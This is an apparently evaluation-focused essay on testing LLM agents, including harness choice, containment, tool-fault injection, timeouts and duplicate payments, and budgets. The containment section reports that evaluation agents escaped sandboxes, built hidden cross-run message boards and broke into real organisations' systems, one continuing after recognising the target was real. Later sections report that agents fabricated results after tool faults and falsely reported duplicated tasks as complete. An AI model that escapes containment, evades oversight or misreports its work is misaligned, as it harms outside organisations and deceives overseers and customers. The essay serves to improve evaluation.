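Published estimates of how much the harness changes a model's score range from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison on GAIA in which Starace found differences of up to 28 points within one model.

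Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suspected that some of these gaps were ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of these tasks in every harness. On the larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

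OpenCode was an exception with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently in part because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

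Two other benchmarks found similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, though one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the three harnesses. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found that the harness had a modest effect on scores and a large effect on running time.

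Harness parity can still matter despite these averages, because Liu and Han compared three mature products, while an outside evaluator might replace the developer's harness with an improvised one. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. They also cite evidence that models trained on runs from one harness can lose up to 29 points in another. This could happen to a refund agent trained in the developer's own software.

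*Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven harnesses, found mixed evidence that the choice of harness matters less for better models. Under a lenient pass mark, better models' results varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but when only full marks counted, there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

Huyut's simulated bank is the closest comparison for the refund agent, because it includes rules on refunds. Four open-weight models each attempted 156 cases in five harnesses. One harness did all the lookups in advance, one let the model call tools step by step, one hid the bank's manual behind a search tool, one added a long customer history, and one had a second copy of the model review every action. Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. However, one model got 82.1% of cases right when it had to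 search for the rules and 93.6% with the reviewer, which moved it from last place to first. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 points. A test of whether harness effects differ between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07), and the models were fairly small and had reasoning switched off.

The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It did not help with a rule that lets customers cancel a loan within 14 days. The models were right on that rule only 67% to 71% of the time in every harness. They had to count days from calendar dates, and the reviewer, a second copy of the same model, presumably made the same error. The shop's 30-day limit requires the same calculation, so a reviewer may not help there either.

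Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular policy and harness are one of the exceptional pairs, so the safest approach is to test the pair that will be deployed. The evaluator can check that the test matches the production configuration by saving the complete text sent to the model at each step in both and comparing them. Only the customers, orders and credentials should differ. The grader's software needs checking as well. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 attempts failed because the agent and the grader used different versions of the same program.

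### When the test environment is open

Full parity would give the agent the same internet access it will have after release, but the agent may then look up the answers or affect people outside the test. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model.

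Blocking traffic is part of containment, the set of measures that keep an agent's actions inside the test. In 2026, two developers found that their containment had failed.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet. Agents in separate runs shared this service and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

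OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The staff who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know how important these findings were. They repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board and were online again. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July. That analysis therefore did not examine the missed warnings of May and June.

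The choice of tasks contributed too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. An evaluator can reduce the pressure to take such risks by removing impossible tasks and accepting "I could not do this" as a proper way to end a run.

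In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it is isolating its test machines more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor the agents' reasoning. It also plans regular automated security tests and a central process for handling incidents.

Anthropic's containment failed more simply, because a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment left the internet connection open. The agents were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

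The agents mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer research model stopped once it concluded its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns against relying on three uncontrolled cases. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The open connection and the false prompt support that description, though Opus 4.7's decision to continue does not.

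The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three in July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the time of its report had noticed nothing. Anthropic concludes that evaluators should check every route to the internet before a test, monitor the logs while it runs and state clearly which systems are off limits. It also wants outside suppliers of test environments to meet stricter security standards.

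Both developers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Both say the safeguards in their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour, though each company is judging its own product. A test of dangerous abilities may need reduced safeguards and therefore much stronger containment. A release test of the refund agent, however, should keep the production safeguards on, because customers will use the agent with them on.

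The refund agent is far less likely to attack anyone, but a careless setup could still let it send real money or real emails. The evaluator can give it payment credentials that work only in test mode, and invent customers whose email addresses belong to nobody. The network should block every address except those the test needs, and the evaluator should separately check any service that several runs share. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the internet and the live payment system from inside the agent's environment. If either attempt succeeds, the evaluator has to close the connection before starting the test.

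## Injected tool failures

The refund agent's test copy of the order system has no Christmas rush, and nobody renames a field in it on a Friday afternoon. Its tools will work nearly every time. Live services do fail by themselves, but an evaluator can't choose when or how, and can rarely repeat a failure for a second agent. Fault injection solves this by deliberately making a tool fail, answer wrongly or answer late during a test. (Correct but slow answers mainly test waiting times and limits, so they need a test of their own.)

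### Four kinds of fault

How the agent should respond to a fault depends on whether the fault comes with an error message (an announced fault) or produces a wrong or incomplete result without one (a silent fault). It also depends on whether the fault clears when the agent tries again (a passing fault) or remains however often it tries (a persistent fault).

| Fault | Example for the refund agent | Right response |
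|---|---|---|
| Announced, passing | The order lookup returns "service unavailable" once | Retry the lookup |
| Announced, persistent | The refund tool returns "permission denied" every time | Switch to another permitted tool if there is one, otherwise stop, tell the customer that no refund has gone out, and hand the case to staff |
| Silent, passing | The order lookup omits the kettle once | Spot the gap and look again |
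| Silent, persistent | The order lookup omits the kettle every time | Check another source, or stop and report that the record looks incomplete |

ToolMaze, a 2026 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, combines the same two properties in tasks that an agent can solve in more than one way. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that agents in ToolMaze recovered least well from silent faults, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents trusting corrupted results too much.

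Announced faults are more varied than the table shows. Woo and colleagues add errors that the agent can fix by changing its call, such as an empty required value. They also distinguish ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, for which no single response is right. Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee the right response. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was enough.

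If faults come and go at random, the score can reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that retries everything looks robust whenever the fault happens to clear, while a sensible choice can fail because the fault persists. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies in advance whether the original tool will work again, the agent has to switch to another tool, or no route remains. It scores only the first two situations, because the benchmarks it builds on give no credit for correctly giving up.

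The shop's evaluator can write that credit into the task. If the refund tool is permanently blocked, the run passes only if the agent hands the case to staff and does not tell the customer that a refund is coming.

### How to inject a fault

The evaluator puts a small program between the harness and the tools. The program lets most calls through and alters the chosen one. The procedure has six steps:

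1. Run every task without faults, several times, to get a clean baseline.
2. Choose the target call by tool and, if necessary, by argument, for example the first lookup of order 1182.
3. Set the persistence rule, which determines what later calls to the same tool return.
4. Fix the seed for the injector's random choices, so that every agent faces the same faults. (The agent's own behaviour will still vary from run to run.)
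5. Score the final answer and the final database against the known truth.
6. Confirm that the fault fired and that it changed something.

Skipping the repeated clean runs can lead to false conclusions. Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-turn tasks, for a total of 1,920 runs, and counted a run with an injected fault as recovered if it ended in the same state as the model's own clean run. But two clean runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Timeouts, renamed parameters and silently altered values had no effect distinguishable from ordinary variation. With only one clean run per task, the evaluator might have blamed the faults for all the mismatches.

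Some faults never fire because the agent never makes the target call. In the same experiments, timeouts fired in 99% of the runs meant to have them, but tool removals fired in only 71% and parameter renames in 74%. Even though Kraishan chose the target calls for these two faults from the correct solution path, agents often did not make them. Kraishan reasonably excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, but the remaining runs may come from a different mix of tasks, so the evaluator should report both the number of runs assigned each fault and the number in which it fired.

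Some of the difference in recovery between faults may also reflect how much work the agent had done before the fault. Half of the timeouts and altered values occurred by the agent's second step, while half of the other two faults occurred by the fifth.

Before collecting any data, Kraishan automatically checked the injector on every task. The check confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, each fault fired exactly once, and an altered value left the underlying data untouched. For the refund agent, a silent fault should likewise hide the kettle from the agent without deleting it from the order. If the database itself changes, the grader may compare the agent's answer with a corrupted record.

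A silent fault should also leave the agent some way to detect it. If the lookup lists only the mugs at €25 but still gives an order total of €65, a careful agent can see that something is missing. If the injector also adjusts the total to match, the only sign of the fault is the customer's claim that she bought a kettle.

The language model behind the agent is usually a network service too, and it can fail as the others do. AgentChaos, a 2026 framework by Tan and colleagues, alters the responses from that service. Woo and colleagues report that it reduced single-attempt success by up to 50 points. The policy can do nothing when its output never arrives, so this mainly tests the harness, and the evaluator should report the results separately from those for tool faults.

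### Faults per call and faults per run

Instead of targeting one call, the evaluator can make every call fail with the same probability f. A run with n calls then meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When each call has a 20% chance of a fault, the three-call kettle run has at least one fault about half the time. A ten-call run has at least one 89% of the time, and two on average. The 20% figure alone therefore makes the faults sound much less disruptive than they are.

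A fixed fault rate per call also puts careful agents at a disadvantage. An agent that rereads the order before paying makes more calls, and so meets more faults, than one that doesn't. Injecting one planned fault per run avoids this, but it can't show how an agent copes with several failures in a row.

Chen and colleagues varied the rate of injected faults for the small model Qwen3-4B on 402 retail tasks. They allowed at most five random faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool. The last column shows each pass rate divided by the pass rate without injected faults.

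| Faults per call | Chance of a fault in ten calls | Pass rate | Share of clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 40% | 53.2% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 65% | 49.0% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 89% | 35.3% | 0.55 |
| 40% | 99% | 21.6% | 0.34 |

The same model keeps 83% or 34% of its clean performance depending on the failure rate the evaluator chose. The shop can check its own logs to see how often its order system fails. Testing at a much higher rate helps find weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't predict how many customers the agent will fail.

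Chen and colleagues compared seven models on ten sets of tasks at the 40% rate. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The exception occurred on a set of only 50 tasks, and they attribute it and several of the smaller declines to noise. Models that scored similarly without injected failures sometimes declined by very different amounts. On one set of retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 64.9% to 56.1%, while GLM-4.7 fell from 60.5% to 29.8%.

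### What agents do when tools fail

An agent that fails a task may admit the failure or invent a result, and a pass rate counts both as failures. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) distinguished between these outcomes in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They built 30 tasks using real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. Every task has a second way to reach the answer if the first tool fails.

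Four agents attempted the tasks under nine types of fault. Three types were passing faults, with a 50% chance that a retry would succeed, and six were persistent. With three repetitions of each combination, this came to 2,100 runs with faults. A language model that was not one of the agents compared each final answer with the known truth and sorted it into one of three outcomes:

- Correct, including answers reached by a valid workaround.
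- Fabricated, meaning that the answer asserts a wrong or unsupported value.
- Honest failure, meaning that the agent reports the data as unavailable or gives no result.

Overall, 45.6% of runs were correct, 17.3% involved fabrication, and 37.1% were honest failures. DeepSeek-V4 had the highest share of correct runs (67.6%) and the lowest share with fabrication (5.5%). Llama-3.1-8B did worst on both measures, at 18.9% and 25.9%.

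The outcome also depended on the fault. The table shows six of the nine types.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

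In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table without an error message. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750, in an answer that gave readers no reason to doubt it.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

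The 38.3% for partial results may be too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the original result had only one row. The percentages also include 118 runs, across all fault types, in which the fault never fired.

The results may overstate the effect of the faults. The study gives no accuracy for its clean runs, and its "fabricated" category includes any wrong value the agent states as fact. Some of these agents would probably have made arithmetic mistakes even with perfect tools, so the study can't show how much of the 17.3% the faults caused.

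### Accepting bad data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues argue that when agents invent answers, they usually do so after mistaking a bad result for a good one, long before repeated failures leave them short of steps. After a partial or malformed result, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

In their results, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This comparison needs care because a partial result never visibly fails, so the low-retry group includes the runs with partial results, where fabrication was most common. When a tool denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

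Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the content of the faulty result. At the same point in the same 27 tasks, the tool returned either misleading partial data, an empty but valid result, or a message that the data was unavailable. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message, so the partial data itself must have caused most of the difference. The effect was clear for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%).

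However, an agent may distrust a result without repeating the call. Kraishan checked for distrust more directly by having a language model judge whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem. Agents did so for 91.3% of announced faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also did so in 26.8% of cases where the injector had changed nothing, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected a silent fault. The judge agreed with a human reader in 86% of the runs that both classified.

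The two studies found the same pattern with different tasks and measures, but they used mostly small or older models, and neither tested a current frontier model. An evaluator who injects only error messages will miss the faults that agents handle worst.

### Why another study found almost no damage

Rabanser and colleagues reached a much more comfortable result. They ran the same tasks with and without faults and calculated a fault ratio:

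R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

A ratio of 1 means that faults did not reduce the agent's accuracy. Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and scores on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA were also high. The difference from Kaynar and colleagues' results could come from the faults, how persistent they were, the models or the scoring.

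The two studies tested different faults. In the Princeton experiments, 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, all of which come with an error message. Only 5% were incomplete or truncated results, the type that led to most fabrication in the other study. A model could therefore handle truncated data badly and still have a ratio near 1.

The Princeton faults also cleared more easily. The first recovery attempt had a 30% chance of success, the second 50% and the third 70%. Later calls to the same tool drew a new fault at random. In the other study, six of the nine fault types never cleared.

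There is a further complication in how Rabanser and colleagues describe their injector. The text says that the agent may retry a failed call, but in the printed code the injector makes up to three attempts itself before the agent receives anything. If the experiments ran as printed, a fault reached the agent only when all three attempts had failed, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105.

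The agent would then have encountered a fault on 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of its calls, and 19% of ten-call runs would have included at least one fault, instead of 89%. A ratio near 1 would then be unsurprising.

The difference in models probably explains only part of the result. Rabanser and colleagues tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their 15 also included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and most of the 15 were near the ceiling.

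The scoring method matters because the ratio of faulty-task to clean-task accuracy leaves out tasks the agent fails even without injected faults. An agent that solves 20% of clean tasks and 19% of faulty ones has a ratio of 0.95. Kaynar and colleagues would report the same agent as 19% correct. Without their clean-task accuracy, nobody can convert their figures into a ratio.

The most likely explanations are the kind of fault and the number of faults that reached the agent, but this is a judgement, because neither study ran the other's faults on its own agents. Rabanser and colleagues say that their faults cover only some of those that agents meet in use. Their result is good evidence that agents cope with brief, announced errors, but it gives the shop little evidence about how an agent would handle an order lookup that silently omits the kettle.

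### What the ratio hides

Suppose the evaluator repeats the refund agent's 1,000 runs with one fault in each, choosing only faults that the agent can work around. The share of correct runs falls from 80% to 76%, so the fault ratio is 0.95. Of the other 240 runs, 170 are fabricated and 70 are honest failures. A competing agent also gets 76% right, but only 20 of its runs are fabricated, and the other 220 are honest failures.

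Both agents have the same ratio if they started from the same 80%. The first sends customers 170 false messages, such as one saying that €40 is on its way when the refund tool had returned an error. Those customers will wait, then write again, and some will complain to their bank. The second leaves staff with 220 cases to finish by hand, which takes time but doesn't mislead anyone. Which agent costs the shop less depends on the price of an hour of staff time, but the shop needs all three numbers to compare them.

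The evaluator needs the same three numbers for the clean runs. If the first agent already fabricated in 150 of them, the faults added only 20, and the shop's main problem is that the agent fabricates even when the tools work.

Real agents with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they fabricate. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but DeepSeek fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%.

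Completion rates can make silent faults look harmless. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B passed 33.8% of tasks when tool results contained factual errors, but only 6.2% when there were server errors. In their test, a server error stops the action, while a factual error lets it happen and changes only what the agent reads afterwards, so the final database may be right even when the agent tells the customer something wrong. Grading the final message as well as the database catches such mistakes.

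The three-way grading is also fairly easy to reproduce. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models grade the same runs, and the models assigned the same outcome in 94% of them. They agreed only 67% of the time when naming the kind of misbehaviour, such as a retry loop or drift from the goal.

A few results will not fit neatly into the three outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct runs after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions is a clever repair on a test machine, but if the refund agent gave itself permission to make payments that the shop had blocked, the evaluator should count that as a violation, even if the customer received the right amount.

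### Remedies and their limits

If an agent fabricates too often, its developer will probably change the prompt first. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, mostly where the tool had returned an error. When the tool returned partial results, fabrication did not fall (38% without the instruction and 40% with it), presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing. Kraishan likewise found that telling agents to check every result did not improve their detection of faults.

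The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing the agents' step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6%. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often. The reasoning models changed course more often, but recovery was about the same. Writing out some reasoning may help an agent question odd data, but a model trained to reason at length may be no better at noticing it. Gupta's ReliabilityBench, an early fault-injection framework, tested older models. According to Kaynar and colleagues' summary, it found that an agent that reviewed its own attempts was less robust than a simpler one when several stresses were combined.

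Supervising the agent with a second model and checking its answers with code worked better. Correct runs rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell to 10.8%. The code tested whether the values in an answer appeared in the tool results or followed from them. For partial results, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows follows from the rows the agent received. In the shop's evaluation, an answer can likewise match the log of tool results and still be wrong, so the grader needs the true order.

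The harness can also affect whether an agent reports failure honestly. In an experiment by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary error message, two Qwen models reported the problem in 67% and 50% of runs, and wrote a result file that could only contain invented data in 33% and 50%, respectively. When the harness restated the error in a new user message and asked the agent to tell the user, the agent did so in all 12 runs. The experiment had only six tasks, so the percentages are rough.

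Adding a note to the conversation after a tool error can backfire if the note replaces the failed call. When Llama-3.3-70B hit an error it could not fix, it correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message. It stopped in only 2% when the software replaced the failed call with a note, and in every case when the software kept the failed call and added the note after it. The fault test therefore has to deliver errors exactly as the production harness will.

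Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a summary of alternative tools, recovery rules and past success rates. On held-out retail tasks with faults, the model's pass rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. However, the summary improved during the test because the researchers updated it after each task with the grader's verdict, which a deployed agent rarely gets. On a larger set of tasks that included the training ones, a version without these updates still raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 37.8%, so most of the benefit did not depend on them.

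### A refund that goes through despite a timeout

The refund agent asks the payment system to send €40 and gets a timeout. It tries again, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that €40 is on its way. The first request had also gone through, but its confirmation was lost. The shop's refund tool makes a new payment on every call, so the customer receives €80.

The error message can't tell the agent which of three things has happened:

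| What happened to the first request | What the order shows when the agent checks | Result of the right or obvious next step |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | No refund | The agent retries, and the customer gets €40 |
| It went through, but the confirmation was lost | A refund of €40 | The agent stops, and the customer gets €40 |
| It is still on its way | No refund yet | The agent retries, both payments go through, and the customer gets €80 |

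Checking before a retry solves the second case but not the third. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that no amount of checking can solve the third case unless the agent knows how long a request may be in transit. Suppose first that the original request is lost. The agent must then send another to complete the task, and it does so within some time T of the timeout. Now suppose instead that the original request is late and takes effect after T. If it hasn't appeared in the records when the agent decides, the agent can't distinguish this situation from the first, so it sends a second request here too. The late request then takes effect as well.

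Waiting longer before the retry only makes T larger. If the payment provider guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the timeout, and refunds appear in the records after a further delay of at most λ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ, check the records, and then safely decide whether to retry. Few services publish such a guarantee.

An idempotency key removes the problem by giving the request a unique label that the agent reuses for every retry. The service pays at most once for each label and returns the original confirmation if the request is repeated. The agent can then retry until it gets a response, whichever of the three things has happened.

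Li tested how well this works with nine recent models and three production harnesses, in 25,930 runs across six simulated services. When the models could check whether an action had gone through, the strongest repeated a completed action in 0.5% of runs, and weaker models in 18%. The models in these runs were instructed to perform every action exactly once. Removing that instruction led the weaker and faster models to make markedly more duplicates but did not affect the strongest.

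Even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was still in transit. When the network delivered a single request twice, the rate was 74%, and a duplicate could occur even if the agent didn't retry. Offering an idempotency key on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents attached the key in 98% of runs. A stronger model would help the shop with lost confirmations, but it would need a better refund tool to handle late or repeated requests.

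The choice among the three harnesses had little effect, but automatic retries, in which software between the agent and the service silently repeats failed requests, reduced the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. The refund agent could therefore pay twice without its policy issuing a retry. To find the cause of a double payment, the evaluator needs logs of both the policy's calls and the requests that reached the payment system.

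Many fault tests can't detect a double payment. In the framework by Chen and colleagues, a timed-out call never takes effect, so a blind retry is always safe. Woo and colleagues told their models after a temporary error that the same call was expected to succeed if retried, and they warn against giving this advice for payments. An agent trained or tuned on such tests may learn to retry payments without checking whether the first one went through, which can cost the shop money.

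The evaluator can reproduce all three cases with the test payment system. For a lost request, the injector returns a timeout and forwards nothing. For a lost confirmation, it forwards the refund and replaces the confirmation with the same timeout. For a late request, it returns the timeout immediately and forwards the refund later, possibly after the agent has finished. The timeout message must be identical in all three cases, or the agent could learn to tell them apart by the wording. The grader should wait for late requests to arrive and then add up every payment, because a check that a refund exists for order 1182 would pass even if the customer had received €80.

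The mistake usually can't be detected from the agent's final message either. In Li's study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. Li also counts duplicates that an agent later reversed, since the customer was still charged twice before the reversal.

If the shop can't add a key to its refund tool, the agent's best response to an unresolved timeout is to hand the case to staff and say that the first refund may still go through. Without that warning, an employee could see no refund on the order and issue a second one by hand.

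## Slow tools and exhausted budgets

Suppose a customer reports several damaged items from different orders, and the refund agent needs 20 tool calls to deal with them. At 2 seconds per call, the tools take 40 seconds. If a busy order system adds 15 seconds to every call, they take 340 seconds, and the agent misses a 300-second deadline even though every tool result was correct.

Model calls also count against the time limit. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured a median of 4.23 seconds for a call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and 0.97 seconds for a call to a public web service. At 4.23 seconds per model call, choosing 20 tool calls and writing a final answer takes about 89 seconds. Normal tool time takes another 40, which leaves 171 of the 300 seconds, or less than 9 seconds of added delay per tool call.

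### Which delays to inject

The evaluator can delay a call by holding back a correct result at the point between harness and tools where it injects faults. Adding 15 seconds to each call is easy to repeat, but real delays vary more. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more. If slow calls occur independently, a 20-call run has a 64% chance of containing at least one. *TraceLab* (2026) found that a few slow calls also dominate total tool time in coding sessions.

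The shop's own logs are the best guide to realistic delays. The evaluator can sample delays from them at random, then add runs with a single long stall and runs in which a tool never responds. A long stall may trigger the tool's timeout, and the agent then gets an error even though the refund may have gone through. Runs in which a tool never responds test whether the harness has a timeout.

In one early experiment, delay alone did little harm. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo (2025) gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, with a limit of 60 seconds per run. All 45 runs with slow tools ended in a correct answer because the agent waited. In another 45 runs, the tool never responded, and 28 of these reached the time limit. Agents answered correctly in 15 of the 45, but only when they never called the blocked tool. An agent can do simple arithmetic without a calculator,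 but the refund agent can't find out what an order contains without its tool.

Iannillo calls these results preliminary. The tasks needed few calls, the models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) are old, and the paper doesn't give the length of the delays. The experiment therefore shows only that waiting is harmless when the time limit is generous, not how much delay an agent tolerates.

### Tasks with a deadline

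Sometimes a deadline is part of the task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps. In one task, the agent has to message colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model reasons, so an agent that reasons for too long misses the deadline.

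More reasoning helped GPT-5 on tasks that require many actions in the right order, but hurt it on the timed tasks.

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Tasks with many actions | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To find out how much of this was due to speed, Froger and colleagues repeated the timed tasks in an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second however long the model needs. GPT-5 with high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains many of the failures, but about two-thirds of the tasks remained unsolved in instant mode. Some required nearly simultaneous actions, which the test harness couldn't perform. The models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the same comparison would help with the refund agent. If it misses deadlines only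 when its reasoning time counts, a faster model or less reasoning may fix the problem.

A simulated clock also makes delay tests much quicker. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, says that the clock stops during each model call and then jumps forward by the time the call took. An evaluator can add tool delays in the same way, without waiting for them. Otherwise, adding 300 seconds to each of the shop's 1,000 runs would add 83 hours if they ran one after another. The production timeouts must also follow the simulated clock, or a tool that is 70 simulated seconds late will never trigger them.

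### Limits the agent cannot see

An agent's programs may run on a machine with too little memory, or its model calls may queue behind other users' calls. The prompt mentions neither limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of machine resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six resource configurations. The strictest shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than in the strictest configuration.

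Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the margin of noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that tight limits had ruled out. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of statistics software, and the installation ran out of memory under tight limits. Other models avoided the problem by writing the necessary mathematics from scratch.

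The effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, and memory would hardly matter for a refund agent that runs no programs of its own. Response times matter more. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but did not measure this. An outside evaluator usually can't reserve hardware for its tests as a developer can, but it can spread the runs over several days, include the shop's busiest hours, and record every response time.

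Anthropic advises scepticism about differences below 3 points in public rankings of coding agents unless the configurations match. In a release test, both the machines and the harness should match production.

### Five budgets

Budget exhaustion means reaching a limit before finishing the task. A harness can limit five things, and an agent may run out of one while it has plenty of the others.

| Budget | What uses it up | What can happen to the refund agent at the limit |
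|---|---|---|
| Tokens (short pieces of text) | Everything the model reads and writes over the run, including its reasoning | Its last message stops in mid-sentence |
| Context | The text the model has to take in at one time | The harness drops or summarises old messages, and the agent forgets that only the kettle broke |
| Tool calls | Lookups, payments, retries | It has read the order but can't pay the refund |
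| Time | The model, the tools and any waiting | The customer's chat closes |
| Money | Fees for the model and for paid tools | The run ends, although calls and time remain |

The €40 refund isn't part of the money budget here, though the shop may also want to limit how much the agent can pay out in a day.

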